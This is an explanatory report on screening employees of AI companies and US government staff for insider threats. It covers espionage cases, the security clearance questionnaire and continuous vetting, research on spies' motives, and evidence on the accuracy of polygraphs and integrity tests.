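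AI companies now train their staff to recognise the approach that comes before such a payment. In one scenario OpenAI has used, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint, a spy keeps turning up at a playground with a child, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work. OpenAI has also warned employees about offers of money and about agents who use romance or sex. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. The training is meant to get employees who were honest when they joined to report an approach before they have done anything wrong, but someone who has already accepted an offer has an obvious reason not to report it.

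### Xuechen Li and staff who move to competitors

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who left to join OpenAI, claiming that he had taken confidential files with him. The accusation involves a competitor and no foreign state, and a civil claim is not a finding that he took the files. OpenAI and Apple have also been in litigation over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs.

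Engineers often move between AI companies. Their employers can prohibit them from copying files, but they will still remember which training methods failed. Asking engineers about their plans is therefore unlikely to separate ordinary job changes from damaging ones. A hiring question such as "Would you ever work for a competitor?" would flag many of the engineers who answered honestly.

A check on this risk is most useful when the employee gives notice or accepts another offer. The employer can then end access to sensitive files and review recent downloads. It can do little about copies the employee made before anyone knew they were leaving, as Ding's uploads illustrate.

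### Workers who apply under a false name

Ding, Alfozan and Abouammo all worked under their own names, but the North Korean operatives who pose as remote workers to get jobs at technology companies do not. If an applicant uses another person's identity, the answers on a hiring form about education, debts and convictions describe that other person, so the screener may verify all of them and still know nothing about the applicant.

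Identity checks have to come first, because every later result is only as reliable as the match between the worker and the name. Suppose, for illustration, that an identity check exposes 70% of applicants who use someone else's name. For the remaining 30%, the screener checks the criminal record, credit and qualifications of the name's real owner. If that owner has a clean record, a dozen further checks could pass all of these applicants. The extra checks might even do harm by making the employer more confident in the wrong person.

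A single check at hiring may not be enough for remote staff, because the person interviewed may not be the one who later does the work. The employer has to confirm periodically that the same person is using the account. This problem also arose in a physical office with Ding's badge, and it arises at any company when hackers take over an employee's account. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some of the company's internal systems. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which thanked them. Even careful vetting of those employees would not have covered the researchers using their accounts.

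Identity checks do not help with the other cases. Aviv Nahum, the chief executive of a startup that sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that the traditional approach is to verify who someone is and then trust what they do, which can miss a threat that develops over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in this view, but the dates in the Ding case support it, and so would those in the Alfozan case if prosecutors prove their allegations.

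### The cases that come to light

These people are a biased sample, as the cases in the CPNI study were, because the sample includes only people who were noticed. Ding kept files in a personal account with his employer's cloud service, and staff found the recorder at OpenAI during what the Financial Times described as a routine check. Three of the people had ties to the country that prosecutors linked to their alleged conduct, but a biased sample is a weak basis for a profile.

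The known cases are biased in other ways too. Investigators may look harder at employees with connections to China or Saudi Arabia, which would put more such people among the known cases even if others were equally likely to steal. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, particularly when a trial would expose its secrets or embarrass it before a stock market listing. Accusations can also be wrong, in which case a list that includes unproven allegations will overstate the number of harmful insiders.

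After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, who runs a security assessment firm, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". If that were right, companies would be catching about one harmful insider in seven. Nobody has published the data needed to test this. There could be no other spies at AI companies or dozens, depending on how often a search like OpenAI's detects a spy.

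The dates in Ding's case, and those alleged in Alfozan's, fit CPNI's finding that most known insiders turned after joining. They do not rule out an earlier plan, since an infiltrator might wait years before acting. But waiting also helps an infiltrator pass a hiring check, so employers have reason to check again later whether an employee turned after joining or planned to spy from the start.

### How widely information was available inside OpenAI

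The damage an insider can do depends on what their job gives them access to. After OpenAI disclosed the recorder, several former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that some staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

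Their main complaint was how much an ordinary employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository (a monorepo). The five people said anyone with access to the code could look up the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI and one of the five said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

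The size and disorder of the code used to offer some protection, because an intruder would have needed a long time to find anything useful. AI agents can now search it quickly. An employee can also search quickly with a company's own tools, as the allegations about Alfozan's searches suggest. A product engineer who wanted to know which executives would meet Saudi ministers once had to ask colleagues, some of whom might have wondered why. An engineer with a search tool can avoid those questions unless somebody reviews its logs.

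OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. If so, the wide access that former staff described exposed research ideas and engineering methods more than the weights. Those ideas and methods could still help a competitor or a state train a similar model, and knowledge of internal systems could help a thief find the weights.

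Concern about foreign states also predates the Alfozan case. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had broken in and taken details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which means that every employee with a Slack account had access to details of its leading model.

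Wide access also makes every hire sensitive. If a new product engineer at OpenAI can read about most of the company's research, OpenAI has to vet that engineer as strictly as a senior researcher or accept the risk.

Narrower access would ease that choice, but it would also weaken the fairly open research culture that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept because it attracts staff and lets people build on one another's ideas. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so intense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme working. In August, before anyone found the recorder, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

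## The US security clearance questionnaire

Applicants for access to US classified information must fill in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86), and the government spends weeks or months checking their answers before granting access. Few private employers screen people this thoroughly. The clearance system shows what a questionnaire can do when investigators check the answers and lying on the form is a crime.

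### From the form to a decision

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes up to six steps. An agency makes a conditional job offer and sponsors the applicant, who cannot apply for a clearance alone. The applicant then completes the questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints. Next, the agency runs quick checks on identity, citizenship, credit and police records. Some agencies grant interim access before the full investigation. An investigator then checks the answers in detail, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. People who pass go into continuous vetting.

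Applicants give their citizenship, addresses, education, past jobs, relatives, associates and foreign travel. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance FAQs*, they also answer questions about crime, drugs, unpaid debts, alcohol, certain kinds of mental health treatment, computer misuse and subversive activities. Many questions cover the past seven years, some cover ten, and others have no time limit. OPM, the government's personnel office, estimates that the form takes 150 minutes on average, though it probably takes longer for people who have moved often.

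Most of these questions concern things that leave evidence outside the form. The investigator compares the answers with records and, for more sensitive jobs, interviews the applicant and people who know them. The interview can cover any answer on the form, and the investigator may contact the applicant's current employer even if the applicant has objected to this on other forms. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95% of these investigations. The investigator gathers the facts but does not decide whether to grant the clearance.

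Adjudicators apply 13 guidelines from the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or SEAD 4. These cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline explains a concern, then lists conditions that raise it and conditions that mitigate it.

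Under the "whole-person" rule, the adjudicator has to consider all the reliable information about someone, good and bad, past and present. Relevant factors include how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether they have changed and whether anyone could use the conduct to put pressure on them. Adjudicators don't use a points score. They can refuse a clearance because of a single problem or several small ones taken together. They must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security", which means refusing some harmless people to let fewer harmful ones through.

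The guideline on allegiance states, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An adjudicator can find evidence of disloyalty, such as support for sabotage, but a form without such evidence does not show that the applicant is loyal.

### How adjudicators weigh a debt or a foreign relative

Suppose two applicants each owe $40,000 and have missed a year of payments. One lost her job, agreed on a repayment plan with her creditors and has kept to it. Under the financial guideline, the adjudicator can treat her debt as mitigated because its cause was largely beyond her control and she acted responsibly. The other applicant borrowed the money to gamble and hid his losses from his family, so the adjudicator has to consider his self-control and whether someone could blackmail him.

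If an applicant deliberately leaves a debt off the form, the omission also counts against him under the guideline on personal conduct. An adjudicator who would have forgiven the debt might still refuse him for the lie. He can reduce the damage by correcting the form promptly, before anyone confronts him. Adjudicators also worry about wealth without a known legal source, because it may be payment for espionage.

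Adjudicators treat foreign relatives similarly. An applicant who speaks twice a year to a sister teaching in Portugal would probably raise little concern. The concern would be greater if an applicant sent money every month to a brother who worked for the defence ministry of a country known to target American secrets. The country, the brother's job and the closeness of the relationship all make it more likely that someone could use the brother to reach the applicant. The adjudicator may still approve the clearance if the applicant's ties to the United States are so deep that the adjudicator expects the applicant to put US interests first.

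This is more careful than a ban based on nationality. Dual citizenship, for example, does not disqualify anyone by itself. But it is still partly vetting by affiliation, because it considers facts the applicant cannot change, such as where a brother lives. The adjudicator must also predict how someone would behave in a conflict that may never happen, and no record can confirm that prediction.

### What the form does apart from detecting spies

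An applicant who lists four employers and three addresses has given the investigator seven places to find people who knew them. Lying is also risky, because knowingly falsifying or hiding an important fact on the form is a felony, with up to five years in prison. According to OPM, agencies generally dismiss or refuse people who have deliberately falsified the form. If current federal employees answer truthfully in the three sections on drugs, computer misuse and certain associations, prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a later criminal case.

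Another five years in prison for a false answer is probably a weak deterrent to a committed spy, who already risks a much longer sentence. It may matter more to someone tempted to hide a debt or a past arrest. The penalty can also help prosecutors, because the espionage laws require strict proof of what the accused knew and intended, and a false answer may be easier to prove.

The vetting probably deters some people with something to hide, but it also deters others. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the process. Nobody can tell how many harmful applicants were among those who gave up.

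Old forms also provide a baseline. OPM warns applicants that officials may compare their answers with those on earlier forms. A new foreign business or a suddenly repaid debt stands out more against an earlier answer, but only if someone checks the new one.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes someone who got around a similar rule. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old contractor at a US military headquarters in Hawaii, began a relationship with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student and passed her classified information. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, and he reported her under a masculine version of her name. A reviewer would have had to find out who she was to see the problem.

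### Ana Montes

Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1985. Herbig recounts that Marta Velazquez, a fellow student and Cuban agent, had recruited her. In March 1985 the two women flew to Madrid, where Cuban agents gave them false passports, and traveled on through Prague to Cuba. Their training covered encrypted radio messages and practice for polygraph examinations. Montes later became the DIA's top intelligence official on Cuba.

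The form did little to stop her because an honest answer would have ended her application. A check of her own passport might have shown a trip to Spain, which would have looked like a holiday.

The investigation before hiring failed to detect Montes's recruitment, although any ordinary investigation would have struggled to do so. Without evidence of it, the adjudicator had little reason to refuse her. Later supervision produced a lead in 1996, when a colleague told a DIA security official that he suspected Cuban influence. The official interviewed Montes, who admitted nothing, and he took the matter no further for four years. When he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, he passed on the old suspicion. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. The colleague's vague suspicion was closer to the truth than her paperwork, but it led to her arrest only when combined with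 the FBI's separate evidence.

### Aldrich Ames

Ames joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1962 and offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money. No question on his original form could have revealed a decision he made 23 years later. According to Herbig, he was the only person who started in the 1980s and became a millionaire from spying.

His later checks are harder to excuse. He passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991. In 1989 he paid cash for a $540,000 house on a government salary, and he explained his wealth by saying that his wife's family in Colombia was rich. Today's guidelines list unexplained affluence as a concern and a legal source of income as mitigation, so a story like his could satisfy an adjudicator. Testing it required a financial investigation, which the CIA was slow to carry out even though it knew that someone was betraying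 its agents in the Soviet Union.

The CIA's reinvestigation and supervision of Aldrich Ames failed. If the agency had given him another questionnaire, he could have repeated his story that his wealth came from his Colombian in-laws. He would have found it much harder to explain his bank records, which showed large deposits that did not come from Colombia. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

### Jack Teixeira

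Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer networks in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on Discord, a chat platform. He was 21 when the FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Unlike in the other two cases, people had seen warning signs both before and after he got access.

His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and racial threats, and local police had then refused him a firearms licence. He still received a top secret clearance in 2021. The Air Force's inspector general later found that his unit had not received the results of his clearance investigation, and might have acted sooner if it had known about the questions they raised. The people who would be watching him needed to know about the remarks, even if an adjudicator might reasonably have decided that they did not rule him out,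 since he was a teenager when he made them and the whole-person rule takes age and maturity into account.

In September 2022 superiors caught Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence, and the next month they ordered him to stop looking into material he did not need. Early in 2023 someone again saw him viewing material unrelated to his job. He kept his access until his arrest. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Concludes Jack Teixeira Security Review, Offers Follow On Instructions* (2023) describes a pattern of increasingly flagrant breaches.

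The clearest failure in this case was supervision. The decision to clear him is debatable, but by October 2022 his managers had direct evidence that he was ignoring the rules on classified information, and they could have removed his access without working out his motive.

After the case, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of cleared personnel were trustworthy. That is surely true, and the exceptions are so hard to find with a form because they are rare.

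### The PERSEREC studies

PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, has studied American spies since 1986. Herbig's study, the fourth in its series, covers 209 Americans who began spying or committing related offences between 1947 and 2015. It relies on open sources such as press reports and court records. Most of these people were convicted, but some defected, died or made deals with prosecutors before they could be convicted of espionage.

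Of the 207 people whose route into espionage Herbig could classify, 120 (58%) volunteered and the rest were recruited. Volunteers made up 51% of those who began before 1980, 64% of those who began in the 1980s and 59% of those who began from 1990 onwards. In the most recent group, friends or family brought in about four in ten recruits, and foreign intelligence services brought in the others. A question about contact with foreign officials would miss volunteers who had not yet made any contact and anyone recruited by a relative.

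Just over half of the people in the most recent group were at least 40 when they started spying. If an agency had hired one of them at 25, that person's first form would have been at least 15 years old by then. In the same group, 43% held no clearance when they started, so the clearance process could not have stopped them. Some of them relied on an accomplice with access, some sold what they remembered from old jobs, and others passed on unclassified information.

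The study also measures motives. Herbig counts every motive that coders attributed to each person, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Wish to please someone | 9% | 16% | 33% |
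| Recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Herbig's summary lists money as 41% of all motives in the earliest group and 28% in the latest, which makes the decline look steeper. The coders found more motives per person in recent cases, so money's share shrank even though more than half of recent spies still wanted it.

Herbig attributes the rise in divided loyalties partly to easier travel and communication, and to more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. But some of the rise may come from what prosecutors chose to pursue, because the later group also includes more people charged as foreign agents or under export laws, and these offences are more likely to involve ties to another country.

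Money motivates many spies, but few receive much. Of those who began spying in 1990 or later, 68% received no payment, often because investigators caught them before they were paid. A financial check might find the debts that motivated these spies, but there would be no payments to find.

Because spies are so rare, a common trait reveals little about who is one. The most recent group includes 37 people known to have held a clearance, over 26 years, or between one and two new spies a year. Roughly 4 million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in the late 2010s. Suppose the true number of new spies is ten times the known number, about 14 a year, and a question about debt flags all of them along with 10% of everyone else. Only about one flagged person in 29,000 would be a new spy. The question may still be worth asking for other reasons, but refusing everyone who answers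 "yes" would exclude about 400,000 people.

### Motives reconstructed after an arrest

Herbig's account of the data gives good reasons not to turn a list of spies' motives into a list of questions for applicants. People who have been caught tend to describe their motives favourably. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the offence, but for some of the 209, only the later explanation is available. Coders then had to rank the motives from written sources, without interviewing anyone, and Herbig admits that this was subjective.

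The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, shows how hard it can be to identify a person's motive. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman working for China, took him on trips, paid for his gambling and suggested he might get a job later. A hidden camera filmed Kuo putting a bundle of cash in Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen later denied that money was his motive and blamed alcohol and gambling. Herbig ranks money first among Bergersen's motives, but also lists his wish to please a generous friend and his hopes for the new job.

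Kuo had also told Bergersen that the information was going to Taiwan. If a form had asked Bergersen whether he would ever help Beijing, he could have sincerely answered "no". Kuo had chosen a story that didn't conflict with Bergersen's loyalties, and Nevo expects recruiters to do something similar with AI engineers.

Timing is another difficulty, since Bergersen could not have reported a friendship with Kuo before they met. Two-thirds of the people in the most recent group had more than one motive, and the motives often grew out of events during their careers, such as a divorce or a bad boss. An employer can respond to those events when they happen, but asking about them at hiring mostly produces guesses.

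Questions about motive also put honest applicants at a disadvantage, because someone who admitted wanting money or recognition would look worse than someone who had worked out what the employer wanted to hear.

### Continuous vetting and the new questionnaire

For decades, the government reinvestigated people with clearances every five to ten years. It has now largely replaced this with continuous vetting, part of a reform programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0 that began in 2018. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories of automated checks: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and information specific to the agency. Employees must also report certain changes and worrying behaviour, their own or other people's.

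DCSA stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) still requires contractors at every clearance level to complete a new questionnaire every five years. Self-report therefore remains part of the system, and the new answers can help explain an alert or reveal a gap in the databases.

The Performance Accountability Council reported that 78% of the workforce it intends to cover was in continuous vetting in the April to June quarter of 2026. Walsh and colleagues state that all federal employees, contractors and service members are now enrolled, but the official figure is more detailed and probably more reliable. Much of the gap is outside the most sensitive jobs. Coverage was 54% among staff in non-sensitive public trust positions, and enrolment of low-risk staff is not due to begin until 2027. The council expects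 to cover everyone by September 2028.

It is less clear how well the checks work. The council attributes part of a rise in DCSA's workload to follow-up on continuous vetting alerts, but its report doesn't give the number of alerts or how many uncovered a serious problem, so nobody outside the government can estimate the system's positive predictive value. The council rated its own progress on managing risk "poor", citing delays to improvements in continuous vetting.

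The three cases give a rough idea of what these checks could catch. They could well have caught Ames, whose deposits and spending were far too high for his salary. Montes spied mainly out of conviction and travelled to Cuba on false passports, so financial and travel records would probably have shown little. Teixeira's warning signs came from what he did on a classified network, which none of the general database checks covers. His managers already had the evidence, so another alert would have helped only if they had acted on it.

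Investigations have become faster but remain slow. DCSA had 121,000 open cases in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, up from 101,000 the quarter before but down from 203,000 a year earlier. The fastest 90% of initial high-risk investigations took 67 days on average, compared with 157 days three quarters earlier. The average for all of them was 82 days, which implies that the slowest tenth averaged roughly 220. Those cases probably include many of the applicants with complicated finances or family abroad, for whom the investigation matters most. The whole process was projected to take 146 days for the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, nearly twice the target of 75.

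Paperwork errors cause some of the delay. DCSA rejected 2.9% of submissions in that quarter for faults such as incomplete forms or missing fingerprints, and rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

A new form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ), is supposed to reduce these errors. The White House budget office approved it in November 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). It will replace the SF-86 and the forms for less sensitive jobs. It has four parts, so applicants answer only the questions their position requires. ClearanceJobs had reported that full use was projected for spring 2026, but DCSA began only a limited internal rollout that April and collected just over 300 of the new forms by the end of June. The council now aims to use the PVQ for all vetting by September 2027, so most applicants in late 2026 still fill in one of the old forms.

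The PVQ has simpler questions and will eventually fill in some answers from existing records. Applicants should therefore make fewer innocent mistakes, which would leave investigators fewer false discrepancies to check. These changes will not make applicants more honest about what the records do not show.

Agencies are also automating some adjudication. By mid-2026, 39 agencies were using a service called eVetting to decide less complex cases without manual review, against a target of 68. This gives adjudicators more time for difficult files, but risks missing applicants whose files look simple because they have hidden something well, as Montes had.

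The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018. It cited slow processing, a lack of measures for the quality of investigations, and weaknesses in the computer systems. In 2023 GAO said that the Defense Department needed a reliable schedule and cost estimate for its new vetting system, the National Background Investigation Services. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job site for people with clearances, gives fiscal 2027 as the target for completing development of the system and projects another $2.2 billion in costs through 2031. According to the post, the new system does not yet run continuous vetting, which still depends on older software.

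## Polygraphs and integrity tests: what the measurements show

Clearance investigators mostly check an applicant's answers against records and what other people remember. Polygraph examinations and written integrity tests are meant to measure honesty more directly. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph examinations while spying for Moscow, but one case is not enough to calculate an error rate. Researchers have tried both methods on thousands of people, which makes it possible to estimate how many harmful insiders each would find.

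### The evidence on polygraph accuracy

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In the most common format, the examiner compares reactions to the relevant questions with reactions to other questions about past misconduct. The instrument measures arousal, which can come from lying but also from nerves or fear of a false accusation.

The US Energy Department has used polygraphs to screen staff with access to its most sensitive nuclear information. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the questions covered espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks, unauthorised foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government information or defence systems. In August 1999 the department proposed testing 3,000 people instead of 800, and that autumn Congress approved legislation raising the number to 13,000.

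The most thorough assessment of such screening is still the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written by a committee of scientists. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which dealt with specific incidents, usually mock crimes that researchers had told some volunteers to commit and then deny. It rated most of the relevant research below the standard that US science agencies normally require for funding.

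The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations, mainly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The National Research Council summarised each study with an accuracy index, the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in seven sets of examinations from real investigations. When about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100% across studies.

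Polygraphs are probably less accurate in ordinary use than in these studies. The laboratory volunteers had little to lose, and researchers could use a police case only if a confession or other strong evidence had settled who was lying. Examiners in real cases often knew something about the evidence beforehand, which could have influenced both the examination and the result.

### Why screening is harder than investigating a theft

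A polygraph examiner investigating a theft can ask a specific question, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both people know what would make the answer false. An examiner screening employees has to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Someone who once complained to a spouse about a project may not know whether the truthful answer is yes. General questions also resemble the comparison questions, so the examiner has less contrast to interpret.

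Screening also differs from the specific-incident studies in the proportion of liars. Hardly any of the people who take a screening test are spies, whereas about half of the examinees were guilty in many of the studies, and more than 20% were in almost all of them.

The committee found only a few studies that tried to reproduce screening. In one experiment, examiners missed 66% of the guilty volunteers. A Defense Department study of the test that the Energy Department used found much better accuracy, with an index of 0.90. But its examiners questioned truthful people who had failed, looked for innocent explanations and dropped some of those people from the results. They made no comparable search among the liars, so the study probably understates the false positive rate.

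The only available study of a real screening programme covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. It gave an index of 0.81 but did not meet the committee's minimum quality standard. The questions were about traffic and felony convictions, bankruptcy and recent marijuana use, and an employer could have looked up most of the answers.

In several of the experiments, examiners could tell that a person was lying, but not reliably which answer was the lie. This is a problem for anyone who relies on follow-up questioning. An examiner might press an employee about foreign contacts, get an admission about an unreported holiday acquaintance and close the matter without discovering that the employee had lied about copying files.

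Whether polygraphs are fair is also unresolved. Laboratory psychology gives some reason to expect that truthful people will react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if the examiner already suspects them. In one set of 1,141 training examinations, false positives were significantly more common among truthful African Americans than among truthful white examinees. Nobody published a report on that set, and a separate study of 375 examinations found no reliable difference in accuracy, so the evidence for and against bias is thin.

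### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what these accuracy figures mean for screening, the committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, taking a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90. It thought real screening was unlikely to be this accurate. The agency giving the test can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing.

| How the agency sets the threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
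|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To spare loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail, and about one in 200 of them is a spy. With the second, only 41 fail and about one in 20 is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The National Research Council warned that the exact numbers shouldn't be taken literally because they depend on a simple statistical model, but it expected any credible model to give results of the same order of magnitude.

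The rarity of spies matters more here than the quality of the test. Suppose the accuracy index is 0.80 and the agency sets the threshold to catch half of all liars. Among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. Among employees, of whom one in 1,000 is a spy, only 0.4% of those who fail are lying. This base-rate problem affects any check for rare insider threats, and it explains how a detective who trusts the polygraph and a laboratory scientist who calls it useless can both be right.

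The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It said that if an agency used the polygraph anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation. Doctors often use an imperfect first test in the same way, but they usually have a more accurate second test for the people it flags. The committee knew of no such test for spies. It also worried that spies with training and a strong incentive might learn to distort the results, although it could not establish how often this would work.

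### Deterrence, admissions and false confidence

In response to these numbers, agencies say that catching liars from the charts is only part of the polygraph's purpose. Security officials told the committee that the polygraph revealed far more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. People who believe the machine works may admit things they would leave off a form, or decide not to apply. Investigators can use an admission even if the chart that prompted it was wrong.

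This argument is reasonable, and the committee accepted that the polygraph probably has some value of this kind. But it found hardly any scientific evidence about deterrence and no study measuring what the polygraph adds to other checks. A committed spy who expects the question may also well admit nothing, which leaves the examiner with only the charts to go on.

Agencies appeared to set their thresholds to avoid flagging loyal employees. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people tested, or about 3%, had significant reactions or gave substantive information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the bureau tested about 700 of its staff and said that fewer than 1% had unresolved results. The committee estimated that if Hanssen had taken three such tests during 15 years of spying, he would probably have done considerable damage before any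 of them detected him, even without trying to beat them.

That matters more because the committee found a widespread belief among officials that passing a polygraph cleared an employee of suspicion. A more sensitive threshold flags more innocent employees. At one point, the CIA had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results, and it effectively suspended some of them for years.

Two commissions disagreed about how much to use the polygraph. The Webster Commission, which reviewed FBI security after the Hanssen case, wanted more testing there but opposed punishing anyone based on a polygraph result alone. The Hamre Commission, which studied the Energy Department's laboratories, wanted less testing and put more weight on management and technical changes that would make espionage harder to commit and easier to detect. The department eventually cut testing from more than 20,000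 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviews the literature since the National Research Council's 2003 report, including a new method of estimating accuracy. It concludes that the quality of research had changed little and that the report's conclusions still held. It also says that supporters of the technique misread the Council when they cite it to support their claim of at least 90% accuracy. *Lie Detection*, a survey of a wider range of methods, rates physiological measures above watching someone's demeanour, but puts all of them well below the criminal standard of proof.

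### Two kinds of integrity test

Integrity tests are cheaper than polygraphs, and private employers use them far more. In the 1980s, employers in the United States gave more than 2.5 million of them a year, mostly in shops, banks and restaurants. The applicant answers written questions, and the employer receives a score.

An overt test asks openly about dishonesty. It may include an item such as "Most people would take supplies home if nobody counted them", with which the applicant agrees or disagrees. Some overt tests also ask for admissions of past theft. A personality-based test has a less obvious purpose. It might use an item such as "I often act before I have thought things through", and its score reflects traits such as dependability and self-control. (Both items are invented, but they are typical of the kinds of question that publishers use.)

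Someone who thinks that everybody steals may be more willing to steal, and someone who acts on impulse may break more rules. A good deal of evidence supports both ideas, but researchers disagree about how strong the connection is.

### The argument over integrity tests

The most influential analysis is *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), which Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt wrote for PERSEREC, the centre that also studied American spies. A version appeared in a psychology journal in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. They pooled 665 validity coefficients covering more than 576,000 data points. A validity coefficient is the correlation between test scores and an outcome at work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

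After statistical corrections, integrity test scores had a correlation of 0.34 with job performance and 0.47 with misconduct. Overt tests correlated more strongly with misconduct than personality-based tests did (0.55 and 0.32). But much of the evidence on misconduct came from people's own admissions. The correlation was 0.58 where employees reported their own misconduct and 0.32 where researchers used outside measures, such as personnel records or supervisors' reports.

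Twenty years later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, by Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, applied stricter rules about which studies to include. It kept 104 studies with 134 independent samples, about half of which came from companies that publish the tests. Its estimates were lower, particularly for research done independently of test publishers.

| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
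|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.34 | 0.27 in publishers' studies, 0.12 in others |
| Misconduct that people admitted | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct measured in other ways | 0.32 | 0.11 from other people's reports, 0.15 from records |

The gap between the two sets of authors in the first row does not prove that publishers cheated. Publishers may have better data or run larger studies, but they may also withhold disappointing results. Ones and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and found almost no correlation (−0.02) between a study's validity and whether it was published, but this doesn't settle the matter because publishers can write journal articles too. The team also calculated 126 of its coefficients from data sent by publishers or test authors, and consulted the publishers when its coders disagreed about a study.

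Publishers defended their tests in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They pointed out that even the new analysis found a meaningful link with misconduct, and attributed its cautious tone to its limited scope. Other critics said that it left out relevant studies and included some scales that were not integrity tests. In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge's team replied that only about 30% of the earlier studies it could obtain met its criteria. The stricter analysis seems the better guide for a security team, mainly because it separates recorded misconduct from admitted misconduct, and publishers' studies from other studies.

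Part of the remaining disagreement concerns the corrections. According to the National Research Council, the average correlation between test scores and misconduct in the Ones data was 0.33 before any correction. The first correction allows for errors in measuring misconduct. The second is needed because employers don't hire everyone who takes the test, so the people in a study tend to have more similar scores than applicants do, which lowers the correlation. With the average values the Ones team used, the first correction raises 0.33 to about 0.40 and the second raises it to 0.47.

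In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues published a reanalysis of how well many hiring methods predict job performance, and argued that corrections of this sort had often gone too far. Hudson's *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection*, a paper from an assessment firm, accepts that the usual methods often lead to gross overestimates. The reanalysis covered only job performance, so it provides no new estimate of how well these methods predict theft, let alone espionage.

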